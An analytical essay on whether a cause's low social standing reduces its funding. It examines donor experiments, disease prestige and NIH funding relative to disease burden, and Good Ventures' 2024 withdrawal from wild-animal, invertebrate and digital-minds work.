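Most of the money in these studies was hypothetical, including Mary's $100. Berman and colleagues expect donors to rely even more on their feelings when responding to real appeals, because a photograph of a sick child is more moving than a list of ratings. But donors have more time to think about a large gift than participants have to answer a questionnaire.

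In an experiment that the Harvard Gazette (2023) describes, 82 per cent of people kept to their favourite charity when offered a highly effective alternative, even after seeing evidence of the alternative's cost-effectiveness. Many participants were willing to support both. Caviola and Greene report in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* that letting donors split their gift increased donations to the effective charities by 76 per cent. Matching funds that grew with the share given to the effective charity added a further 55 per cent. A website based on this method raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. Donors would probably have been less willing to split their gifts if the effective charities had embarrassed them, but the charities on offer did not necessarily carry a stigma.

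Mistaken beliefs also matter, and Caviola and colleagues distinguish them from motives. Experts think the best charities working on global poverty are about 100 times as cost-effective as typical ones, whereas ordinary people think the best are only about 1.5 times as effective as the average. A donor who believes the second figure expects a gift to an average favourite to do a third less good than a gift to the best charity. If the experts are right, it does about 99 per cent less. For example, training one guide dog costs about $50,000, and the same money could protect about 500 people from trachoma, a disease that causes blindness.

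Few donors look for comparisons of charities' effectiveness. In a survey of 3,000 American donors that Caviola and colleagues cite, 33 per cent said they had researched the charities they considered, and 9 per cent said they gave on the basis of relative effectiveness. Giving donors information about effectiveness has had mixed results. Some experiments found no effect, while in others the proportion of donors choosing an effective charity rose from zero to 17 per cent or more. Berman and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose the top-rated charity when the ratings ran from 0 to 100 than when they all fell between 75 and 100. Some donors will evidently give up a favourite charity if they believe the difference is large enough.

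Donors care about effectiveness in some sense. A review of 124 papers with about 75,000 participants found a correlation of 0.34 between effectiveness and giving, slightly above the 0.25 for empathy, though results varied widely between studies. But effectiveness may influence how much donors give without influencing which cause they choose. Caviola and colleagues note that people dislike charities that waste money within a cause, but resist ranking one cause above another.

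Donors' tastes or ignorance can therefore leave a good charity short of money even when there is no stigma. But what other people respect may have shaped those tastes. Observers approve more of donors who follow an emotional connection than of donors who follow objective measures, so people who support their favourite causes are rarely criticised. They may learn in public to treat charity as a personal matter and then keep doing so in private.

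### Giving with an audience

Researchers can measure the influence of respect more directly by changing who can see the giving. Three economists tried this with 161 Princeton undergraduates, who earned money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. The economists randomly assigned each student to work for either the American Red Cross, which was popular on campus, or the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights organisation that was not. Some students' results stayed private, while the others had to tell everyone in the room afterwards which charity they had worked for and how much they had raised.

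Students who pressed keys to earn money for the Red Cross, with no pay for themselves, averaged 517 pairs of key presses in private and 900 in public. Each press earned less as they went on, so working that much harder in public raised less than a dollar more for the Red Cross.

Students who thought other people disliked their charity made only about 200 to 300 pairs of key presses on average, with no significant difference between public and private. If people avoid being seen to help a disreputable cause, these students should have tried less hard in public. The researchers suspected that effort could hardly fall further, because students who had agreed to take part felt obliged to press the keys at least a little. The experiment also divided its participants into eight groups of about 20, too few to detect a modest drop.

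Publicity still widened the gap between the two charities. Among paid and unpaid students together, those working for the Red Cross pressed about 180 more pairs in private than those working for the NRA, and about 500 more in public. The gap grew because students worked harder for the Red Cross when others could see them. A cause can therefore fall behind its rivals when giving is visible even if it loses none of its own supporters, and its donations alone would show no sign of stigma. This fits the prediction that a cause with low standing should get a larger share when people give anonymously. It isn't a full test, because the students couldn't choose their charity, whereas a donor with a fixed budget might have moved money from one to the other.

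The result also needs repeating on a larger scale. The same economists ran a similar study at a university gym, where 151 people cycled for charities on either side of the debates about guns and abortion. Cycling in public view added about 0.28 miles, too little to distinguish from chance. *The puzzle and challenge*, part of an online review of research on effective giving, warns that much of the evidence about why people give ineffectively comes from small experiments, often on subjects other than charity, and that solid findings are hard to tell from published flukes.

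In a field experiment with donors to a service club at Yale, Karlan and McConnell (2012, *Hey Look at Me*) found that promising public recognition increased gifts. They attribute the increase mainly to a desire to look good, because a laboratory experiment with undergraduates found no evidence that people want recognition in order to encourage others to give. The field experiment involved only one organisation, so it doesn't show whether recognition affects which causes people choose.

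Visibility should matter even more for careers than for donations. A donor can give to fish welfare for years without telling anyone, but a person who works on it has to explain the job to parents, new acquaintances and future employers. If an audience widens the gap in support between respected and disreputable causes, low status should reduce a cause's staff more than its donations, though none of these experiments tested career choices.

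## Does low standing cost a cause money? Evidence from medical research

Medical research is a good place to test the second step of the claim, that a cause's standing affects the resources it receives. Sociologists have asked doctors how much prestige different diseases carry, epidemiologists estimate how much harm each disease does, and governments publish what they spend on studying it. Nobody has comparable figures on prestige, harm and spending for causes as different as cancer and fish farming.

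Respect for patients differs from respect for the people who help them. For example, many people look down on somebody who gets lung cancer after smoking for 40 years, but few look down on the oncologist. The claim is about people who work on a cause or fund it, so the stigma of being ill matters here only if it makes researchers and donors worry about their own reputations.

### How doctors rank diseases

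*Do diseases have a prestige hierarchy?* (Album and Westin, 2008) reports on a 2002 survey of Norwegian senior doctors, general practitioners and final-year medical students. About 880 people replied, rating 38 diseases from 1 to 9 according to the prestige they believed most health personnel would give each one. Heart attack, leukaemia and brain tumour ranked near the top, while anxiety neurosis and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain with no visible cause, ranked near the bottom.

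Doctors are supposed to value all patients equally, so they are probably more candid when asked about other people's opinions than about their own. *Legitimating the illegitimate* (Haldar, Engebretsen and Album, 2015) found that doctors in focus groups discussed the ranking in ways that let them avoid taking a personal stand. Respondents could be wrong about their colleagues, just as Americans underestimate each other's support for climate policy. But a doctor who chooses a field for its reputation will act on what they think their colleagues believe.

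The ranking has hardly changed in a generation. *Stability and change in disease prestige* (Album, Johannessen and Rasmussen, 2017) compared surveys from 1990, 2002 and 2014, and the same three diseases led each time. The four lowest were fibromyalgia, depressive neurosis, anxiety neurosis and cirrhosis of the liver. Stroke moved the most, rising from 33rd place to 29th and then 23rd.

Album and Westin infer from the list that a disease ranks higher if it affects a vital organ in the upper body, if doctors treat it with quick, invasive and technologically sophisticated procedures, and if the typical patient is young or middle-aged. Chronic diseases, diseases not tied to a specific part of the body and diseases of the elderly rank lower. Some of these differences are unrelated to merit, since a year of healthy life is worth the same whichever organ fails. But young patients have more years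 to lose, and a dramatic treatment may indicate that the disease is treatable. Prestige among doctors therefore partly reflects importance and tractability, so its separate effect is hard to isolate.

Prestige seems to influence where doctors work. Swedish doctors earn nearly the same salary in every specialty, so pay can't explain much of their choice. *Sociological analysis of the medical field* (Olsson, Kalén and Ponzer, 2019) describes the team's earlier survey of 262 of these doctors, in which 69 per cent gave surgery high status and only 6 to 7 per cent gave it to geriatrics, psychiatry or laboratory work. High status was associated with doctors' choice of specialty, and many countries struggle to recruit psychiatrists and geriatricians. But doctors may also come to think highly of a field after choosing it, so it is uncertain which causes which. When Olsson and colleagues interviewed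 15 trainees, several gave the work itself as a reason for their choice, such as wanting to use their hands or solve complicated problems.

### How closely research money follows harm

Researchers usually measure a disease's burden, the harm it does, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). This measure adds the years of life people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with each year of illness multiplied by a disability weight, a fraction that is higher for more disabling illnesses. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease with a disability weight of 0.2, and in one year it kills 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived another 30 years. The burden for that year is 100,000 × 0.2 = 20,000 DALYs from illness plus 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 from early death, or 50,000 in all.

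In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared the burden of 29 diseases with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that funding did not correlate with the number of people who had a disease or the number of new cases, but did correlate with disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. AIDS, diabetes, dementia and breast cancer still received more than their DALYs predicted, while peptic ulcer, conditions around birth and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that smoking often causes, received less.

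Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, repeated the comparison for 46 diseases. The correlation between burden and funding was 0.30 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2019, where 1 is a perfect match. On a logarithmic scale, which stops a few huge budgets from dominating, burden explained 29 per cent of the variation in 2019. A disease with twice the burden of another typically got about 46 per cent more funding.

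HIV/AIDS, digestive diseases and urologic diseases received far more NIH funding than their burden predicted, and eating disorders, uterine cancer and psoriasis received far less. HIV/AIDS caused 0.4 per cent of the DALYs lost in the United States in 2019 and received 7.7 per cent of the NIH's money. COPD caused 4.5 per cent and received 0.3 per cent. In these studies, "underfunded" only means that a disease gets less than the NIH usually spends on diseases with a similar burden.

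An earlier analysis, *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, put the largest shortfalls at $719 million for depression, $691 million for injuries and $613 million for COPD. Low standing might help explain the shortfalls for depression and COPD. The shortfall for injuries is harder to explain this way, because studying car crashes carries little stigma.

A disease's past budget predicts its present one much better than its burden does. Funding in 2008 alone explained 88 per cent of the variation in funding in 2019. On that pattern, a disease with a tenth of another's budget in 2008 would still have only about a ninth of it 11 years later. Changes in burden had almost no correlation with changes in funding (0.08). Ballreich and colleagues suggest that scientists and institutes that have spent years working on a disease may press for its funding to continue. A disease that received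 little money in the 1980s because of stigma could therefore still be short of money today, even if the stigma has gone. But low funding could persist in the same way if it began for reasons unrelated to stigma.

*The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found an even weaker link between DALYs and funding for 27 conditions between 1994 and 2019. DALYs explained about 13 per cent of the variation in funding on average when HIV/AIDS was excluded, and almost none when it was included. The result differs from Ballreich's partly because Carter and Gevorkian did not use a logarithmic scale, so a single exceptional disease could ruin the fit.

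They attribute a recent weakening to Alzheimer's disease, which American politicians singled out for a large funding increase. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to about $2.4 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Congress provided this money even though dementia is chronic, mostly affects old people and has no dramatic treatment, all of which should lower its prestige among doctors.

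Diseases that mainly affect women tend to get less funding than their burden predicts. *Gender Disparity in the Funding of Diseases* (Mirin, 2023) compared funding and burden for 74 diseases. Mirin called a disease female-dominant or male-dominant if at least 60 per cent of the Americans affected were of that sex. Of the female-dominant diseases, 14 were underfunded and 8 were overfunded. Of the male-dominant ones, 1 was underfunded and 11 were overfunded. The sizes of the gaps also favoured men.

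Arthur Mirin, an applied mathematician who campaigns for research on chronic fatigue syndrome, attributes this to a long history of marginalizing and stigmatizing women's health. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure stigma. Mirin also notes that the NIH mostly funds proposals rather than diseases, and that reviewers prefer established methods and researchers. A disease that few people studied 40 years ago will therefore attract fewer strong proposals now. Women's earlier lack of political power could have had the same effect.

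### Cancers that people find embarrassing

Charities depend on the public's willingness to be associated with them, so stigma might affect them more than it affects the NIH. Northwestern University's *Many of the deadliest cancers receive the least amount of research funding* (2019) describes a study by the oncologists Suneel Kamath, Sheetal Kircher and Al Benson. They used 2015 tax records to find every American cancer charity with at least $5 million in revenue. The 119 charities raised $5.98 billion, of which general cancer charities raised $4.59 billion.

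Breast cancer, leukaemia, lymphoma and childhood cancers were well funded relative to the harm they caused, while colon, endometrial, liver, cervical, ovarian, pancreatic and lung cancers were poorly funded. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Why do the deadliest cancers receive the least nonprofit funding* reports that 13 breast cancer charities shared $460 million, while two colorectal cancer charities shared $18 million, although colorectal cancer kills more people. Revenue was weakly related to the number of new cases and had essentially no relation to deaths or years of life lost.

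Kamath suspects that people dislike talking about bowels and "private parts", and the study concludes that "disease stigma negatively impacts funding", as Cancer Health reports. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers never measured stigma. They found that cancers linked to smoking and drinking received little funding and inferred that stigma was the reason. Pancreatic cancer was also poorly funded, though few people blame its patients or find the pancreas embarrassing. Breast cancer was the best funded, even though people once avoided mentioning breasts in public too.

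The figures also understate the money some cancers get. The study left out charities with less than $5 million, and general charities spend part of their $4.59 billion on colon and lung cancer. Revenue pays for patient support and education as well as research. *Cancer Funding Disparities* (Ruffino, 2024) reports a later study by Kamath and colleagues that added money from the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH. Between 2015 and 2018, breast cancer received $3.75 billion from the two sources and endometrial cancer received $94 million. Funding correlated well with the number of new cases but poorly with deaths.

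Lung cancer is the most persistent exception. *An analysis of discrepancies between United Kingdom cancer research funding and societal burden* found that years of life lost explained 55 per cent of the variation in British funding among other cancers, but only 11 per cent once lung cancer was included. Lung cancer kills over 1,700 people a year in New Zealand, more than any other cancer, yet the country's only lung cancer charity received $56,412 in 2019. The main leukaemia charity there received about $7.6 million, 134 times as much. These figures come from *Lung Cancer Attracts Greater Stigma than Other Cancer Types*, which also found that lung cancer carries more stigma in New Zealand than other cancers do. This study is closer to a test because it measured stigma, but one unusual cancer can't show that stigma caused the shortfall.

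### What patient campaigns changed

The best evidence that respect influences medical funding comes from *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), in which the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, using data on federal research money, deaths, congressional hearings and the finances of patient groups. The number of large charities campaigning on particular diseases grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

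Campaigning brought in money. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that for every $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease, the NIH and the Department of Defense spent $25,000 more on that disease the following year. Some of that increase might have come anyway, since groups have more reason to lobby when Congress already seems willing to pay. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of rare-disease lobbying groups, also found that lobbying was associated with political support.

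The campaigns also changed what counted as a good argument for funding. Politicians had thought of research money as going to the scientists who made the best case, for everybody's benefit. Campaigners presented patients as the beneficiaries, which encouraged politicians to ask which patients deserved help. Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012) says that funding came to depend partly on "perceived moral worthiness". The Society Pages contrasts muscular dystrophy, whose patients seem blameless, with lung and liver cancer, which people may blame on patients' smoking or drinking.

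AIDS activists had overcome an initially weak government response, and AIDS eventually received more research money than any other disease. Campaigners for other diseases made a second argument, that they got fewer "dollars per death", and politicians pressed the NIH to match funding more closely to mortality. That pressure should have helped lung cancer, which kills more Americans than any other cancer. But Best found that lung and liver cancer received smaller annual funding increases than a model based on deaths and campaigning predicted.

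That shortfall is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether stigma reduces a disease's funding. The model allowed for campaigning, so a lack of organised patients doesn't easily explain it. But it concerns only two cancers, and something else they share, such as a lack of promising treatments to study, could be responsible. The shortfall also didn't last for lung cancer. In Ballreich's figures, the NIH spent 4.3 times as much on breast cancer as on lung cancer in 2008 but only 1.7 times as much in 2019, because lung cancer funding nearly doubled while breast cancer funding fell by a quarter.

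AIDS is strong evidence against any simple version of the claim that low standing costs a cause money. It was among the most stigmatised diseases of the 1980s, yet no disease ended up with more funding. Stigma may have delayed the government's response, but the people affected were numerous, organised and willing to protest in public. There were also good reasons to fund the research generously. HIV is infectious, most of the harm it does is outside the United States and so is left out of American DALY figures, and Carter and Gevorkian note that the research led to treatments for hepatitis C. The AIDS example applies only partly to other causes, because many neglected groups have no members who can campaign for themselves.

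### Whether prestige itself moves money

No published study appears to have tested whether the measured prestige of diseases predicts research funding among diseases of equal burden. Several writers assume it does. Hook, Palfreyman and colleagues (2025), in *The plight of prestige*, state that prestigious illnesses receive more funding, but their own research consists of interviews with six women about living with chronic illness. Nairn, Dring and colleagues (2019), in *LIMPRINT*, attribute the neglect of chronic swelling of the limbs partly to low prestige, though they acknowledge that the prestige studies they cite do not mention the condition.

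Aveyard and Jebb (2022), in *Prevention in practice*, use the same idea to explain why British doctors seldom offer patients help to stop smoking or lose weight, even though this help works and saves money. They add that leading general medical journals often reject papers on prevention and publish so much on cancer that they could be mistaken for cancer journals. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

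Four diseases at the top or bottom of the Norwegian ranking also have a close match in Ballreich's figures for 2019, which allows a rough comparison.

| Disease | Prestige among Norwegian doctors | NIH funding | DALYs lost in the US | Funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Top three | $178 million | 0.67 million | $266 |
| Ischaemic heart disease (the cause of most heart attacks) | Top three | $1,443 million | 8.95 million | $161 |
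| Depressive disorders | Bottom four | $578 million | 2.65 million | $218 |
| Cirrhosis | Bottom four | $351 million | 1.83 million | $192 |

The prestigious diseases have no clear funding advantage. Diseases with a larger burden usually get less funding per DALY, and after adjusting for this, heart disease is the best funded of the four and leukaemia the worst. Four diseases are far too few to rule out an effect, and American officials may not share the views of Norwegian doctors. Still, a very large effect of prestige on NIH funding would probably be visible even in this comparison.

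How much people blame patients for their illness doesn't consistently predict funding either. Lung cancer received about $100 per DALY in 2019 and COPD about $22, which fits the idea that smokers' diseases receive less money. But alcohol use disorders received about $436 and drug use disorders about $265, and people blame those patients at least as much. Both subjects have their own institutes within the NIH, which gives them a protected place in the budget. Stroke, which carries little blame, received only $91.

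Prestige and money could be linked only because both depend on scientific opportunity. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, told senators in 2015 that spending more on a disease won't work if nobody has an idea what to do about it. Fibromyalgia might lack both prestige and research money because doctors don't understand it. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that opportunity explains most of the pattern, because each disease's share of funding has barely changed in decades, while the distribution of breakthroughs surely has. Lack of money can also cause lack of opportunity, since few people will develop ideas about a disease that nobody pays them to study.

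Survival matters too, because people who recover can spend years raising money and telling their stories. Millions of people have survived breast cancer. Best notes that people with pancreatic cancer often die before they can campaign. This would explain why cancer funding tracks the number of new cases more closely than the number of deaths. It also makes lung cancer a poor test of whether stigma reduces funding, since most patients die within a few years.

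Pancreatic cancer is a useful comparison because it is just as deadly but carries less blame. AuntMinnie's *U.S. federal research funding varies by cancer type* reports NIH funding of $8,945 per death for pancreatic cancer and $2,818 for small cell lung cancer, an aggressive type that occurs mostly in smokers. Breast cancer received $69,800, far more than either, which suggests that survival affects funding more than blame does. Stigma could explain the threefold difference between pancreatic and small cell lung cancer, but so could something else that distinguishes them. Dollars per death also make successful fields look overfunded, because a treatment that halves deaths doubles the figure even if spending stays the same.

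Even if blame reduces funding for lung cancer, people may not be acting out of fear of losing respect. Some think patients who never smoked deserve help first, and would give the same way in secret. Others may judge that a dollar spent on discouraging smoking prevents more lung cancer than a dollar spent on research. In that case, a small research budget wouldn't show that anyone was neglecting the disease.

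A better test would use prestige ratings from American officials, researchers and donors, and would adjust for survival and past budgets as well as burden. With only 38 diseases, a correlation would have to reach about 0.32 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest effect could easily be missed. Following diseases whose reputations changed would be more informative. Best has studied how the stigma of diseases declined unevenly over time. According to Best's February 2025 CV, a journal had asked Best and Alina Arseniev-Koehler to revise a paper on how the framing of diseases affects stigma and research funding.

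## A large donor that dropped unpopular causes

Medical research budgets record what funders spent, but not why. In 2024 one of effective altruism's largest donors stopped funding several unpopular kinds of work and discussed his reasons in public. His comments are unusually direct evidence for the second step of the claim, that social status affects where resources go.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy in 2024). In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. By default it would also stop entering new causes. It said that working in so many areas had overstretched its leaders, and that it wanted to concentrate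 on work they felt "more bought in" to. It also said that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant chances to do good.

Neither organisation published a list of the causes Good Ventures was leaving. Online commenters named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp) and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could matter morally). Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, confirmed that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures would not fund it. The overall budget for farm animals stayed the same, so money that might have gone to shrimp or insects went to other work in that programme.

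### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. His capital had seemed almost unlimited, and he and his advisers had wrongly assumed that everything else was too. He had deferred to the advisers for a long time, until he had too many small areas to think about and answer for.

He looked to drop areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". His political donations made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in them and carried on. He had thought about insect welfare for years without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He could imagine changing his mind, but would rather someone who felt strongly about insects took over.

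He also worried about harm to other people's work. He wrote that research on digital minds could encourage the idea that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on humans, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later withdrew the comment because readers took it to mean that he cared only about reputation. He said that he did care morally about digital minds, and that he hoped another donor would fund the research and help explain and defend it.

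Moskovitz objected repeatedly when people summed all this up as "PR risk". He had a point, since the hours a donor spends studying insect welfare have nothing to do with respect, and fear of political retribution is not the same as fear of embarrassment. But a grant takes more effort to defend when other people think poorly of it. Nobody asks a donor to justify malaria nets week after week. The low standing of the causes therefore accounted for some of what he called limited energy, even if he felt it as tiredness rather than shame. His account is more credible on this point because people don't often volunteer that such pressures influenced their giving.

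When Moskovitz called extra information about his decisions an "attack surface", he mainly meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about every boundary he drew. Many people in San Francisco also blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he hadn't voted for Boudin. In 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. He published a clarification, but it helped only a little.

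This experience also bears on whether a donor can avoid disapproval by giving indirectly. Moskovitz had once proposed endowing an independent organisation that would choose its own grants, so that he could truthfully say the decisions were not his. His team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway, and he came to agree. He also felt responsible himself. He disliked discovering that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed, and he no longer wanted to answer for the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong, even if funding it did more good than harm.

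Such demands on a donor's time matter most for small causes. Suppose a donor needs 50 hours a year to understand any cause well enough to answer questions about it. That is half an hour per million dollars for a programme that receives $100 million, but 25 hours per million for one that receives $2 million. A busy donor could sensibly drop the small programme even if each dollar did several times as much good there. This would also happen to a small respectable cause, though a disreputable one needs more hours because more people object to it. Neglected causes are often small, so a donor's limited attention can help keep them neglected even without stigma.

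### Reputation or lack of conviction

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, gave reputation a larger role. In a podcast interview, he argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Coefficient Giving could fund. He said a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, not just safe, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka had a stake in the matter because Lightcone had lost its funding, and the hosts called the episode one-sided. Coefficient Giving sent a written response instead of a guest.

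Part of his account doesn't depend on how he reads anyone's motives. Berger said that Coefficient Giving would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention, and that his staff would face more constraints. If staff respond by not proposing unusual grants, the decision affects more causes than the ones Good Ventures named to its grantees, though nobody can count the proposals that staff never wrote.

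Habryka also said that the funder avoided right-leaning groups in American politics. In the comments on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a discussion among affected groups, one person pointed to earlier grants for immigration work at the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and for a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Another called Habryka's statement false. But when Good Ventures later relaxed its limits, it became willing to consider more right-of-centre work on AI policy, which suggests that it had been turning some away.

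Bad publicity alone doesn't seem to explain the exit. One commenter observed that hostile journalists had written mostly about work that Good Ventures kept, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, and about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been another major donor to the movement until the exchange collapsed in 2022. Hardly any had written about shrimp. A donor who only wanted to avoid criticism would have dropped AI safety first. Moskovitz replied that he expected plenty of criticism to continue and just wanted less of it. He was evidently willing to risk serious harm to his reputation for causes he believed in, but not minor harm for causes he doubted.

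Moskovitz may have been unpersuaded by the causes he dropped. That fits what he said about insects: he preferred chickens after years of thought, so he had considered the cause, whether or not he was right. But he also said he generally believed that the dropped areas were valuable in expectation. And Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds and conducts research on the lives of wild animals, heard from several sources that Coefficient Giving still thought its work effective, according to its appeal *Wild Animal Initiative has urgent need for more funding* (2024). So the specialists who had examined the cause most closely were not the ones who rejected it.

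Because Good Ventures did not disclose the details, other donors could not easily see which causes had lost funding or why. An unexplained refusal of this kind can start a cascade in which other donors refuse too. Moskovitz kept quiet to avoid further arguments, so disapproval of a cause can also reduce what other donors learn about it.

### What happened to the dropped causes

Another foundation soon filled much of the gap for animals. The Navigation Fund, created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, made a non-binding commitment to support, until at least the end of 2026, the regular grantees that Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme could no longer fund. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, described the arrangement in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024). His charity had been receiving about $2 million a year, roughly half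 its budget, from a grant made on Coefficient Giving's advice that ran until June 2026. The Navigation Fund planned to add about $1 million for the following six months. It also gave New York University's programme on wild animal welfare another year and a half of funding at about $200,000 a year.

Wild Animal Initiative did not cut its spending by 40 per cent, to about $2.4 million a year, although Meyer Shorb still thought it would probably have to. According to *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*, the charity's budget was $3.77 million in 2025, and late that year it was $267,000 short of a $4.1 million target for 2026. But the old grant kept paying out until mid-2026, so 2027 will be the first full year without it. The Navigation Fund was due to decide in late 2026 whether to renew its support.

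The exit may have slowed the field's growth more than it threatened its survival. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Coefficient Giving to start funding new projects, perhaps including a field trial of birth control for city rats. In late 2025, the charity still listed research on rodent contraception among the things it would do with extra money. *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* (Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five groups could together use between $3.16 million and $8.23 million more in 2027. The groups made these estimates themselves, and charities have an incentive to say they could use more money.

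The Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives producers equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter, fared better. It had relied on Coefficient Giving for 80 to 90 per cent of its funding, including a two-year grant of $2 million listed in Good Ventures' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2023). The Navigation Fund agreed to cover the shortfall for 2026. In late 2025 the shrimp charity wrote in *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B Ambition* that it had no funding gap, although it could use another $5 million to $10 million to expand.

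Research on insects recovered less fully. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, through 2026, but some of the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding in late 2024. A new foundation, Arthropoda, gave some help to scientists who had lost grants, but had not replaced all the money by then. It later reported spending about $160,000 in a year on seven studies.

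Some charities may have shared the original donor's embarrassment. According to a second-hand explanation in a comment under *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, The Navigation Fund never published a list of the charities it was rescuing because at least one of them thought that being named would harm its reputation. If so, a charity that was willing to do unpopular work, and to take money for it, still didn't want to be associated with the other causes on the list.

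Digital minds attracted new funders before Good Ventures returned. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, announced fellowships and grants on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, together with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The announcement, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*, described the subject as long overlooked but attracting more interest. The AI company Anthropic, for example, had devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its report on Claude 4 to whether the model might matter morally. A second round, described in Longview's *Request for Proposals*, closed in July 2026 and also covered the legal position of AI systems. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) put more emphasis than the year before on how society should respond if AI systems have moral status, or if people believe they do.

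On 1 October 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy and a few other small areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. The announcement did not mention wild animals or invertebrates, and late that year Wild Animal Initiative wrote that Coefficient Giving still didn't fund its cause.

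Strangeness alone does not easily explain this partial return, because the welfare of computer programs sounds at least as odd to most people as the welfare of shrimp. The return fits Moskovitz's stated beliefs better, since he had said that digital minds deserved moral concern but that he was not yet convinced insects did. However, digital minds had also become a more respected subject, and other funders had begun to share the work of defending it, as he had hoped. Either change could have been enough to prompt the return.

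### Dependence on one donor

The exit alarmed grantees largely because a single donor provided so much of their money. Suppose a charity gets 80 per cent of its income from one donor, who has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. If eight donors instead provided 10 per cent each, and each had the same chance of leaving independently of the others, the average loss would still be 8 per cent of income a year, but the chance of losing all 80 per cent in one year would fall from 10 per cent to one in 100 million.

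Stigma can drive donors away at the same time, in which case having eight of them offers much less protection. That doesn't seem to have happened to animal causes in 2024, since after one rich donor withdrew, another who knew about the same oddities and reputational risks stepped in within months. But Meyer Shorb knew of no other funder with both enough money to replace Coefficient Giving and any interest in wild animals. Low standing may well be why the cause has only two possible large donors in the world, or the reason may be that most people don't think wild animals are theirs to help.

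Moskovitz's dominance as a donor also increased the damage to his reputation. Because he paid for so much of the movement, people treated nearly everything it did as his doing, and also blamed him for what he didn't fund. He said this was partly why he would welcome other donors, though he noticed that FTX's arrival hadn't protected him, since outsiders connected him with its founder. Habryka thought that unusual work had attracted donors such as McCaleb, and that dropping it would drive others away. Moskovitz thought the movement's growing oddity was putting funders off. McCaleb's rescue of the animal charities fits Habryka's view, but it can't show how many less adventurous donors stayed away.

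Berger had called relying on one funder a structural risk, and Coefficient Giving has since reduced that reliance. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. New donors will protect the dropped causes only if some are willing to be seen supporting shrimp, insects and wild animals.

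## Farmed animals, fish and insects

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding work on shrimp, insects and wild animals but kept funding work on chickens, cows and pigs, which few other large donors have ever supported. Very little money goes to helping farmed animals relative to their enormous number, and campaigners often suspect that embarrassment is part of the reason.

### The animals and the money

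The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports that farmers slaughtered about 83 billion land animals in 2022, nine in ten of them chickens. More than 23 billion animals live on factory farms at any one time, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence* (2025).

Fish and shrimp are harder to count because the industry reports them by weight. Alison Mood and colleagues converted tonnes into numbers of fish and estimated that farms killed between 78 billion and 171 billion in 2019. Animal Charity Evaluators (2025), in its review *Shrimp Welfare Project*, estimates that seven countries together farm about 284 billion shrimp a year. These countries produce 65 per cent of the world's farmed shrimp by weight, which implies about 440 billion worldwide. Abraham Rowe of Rethink Priorities estimated in 2020 that farms raised between 1 trillion and 1.2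 trillion insects a year.

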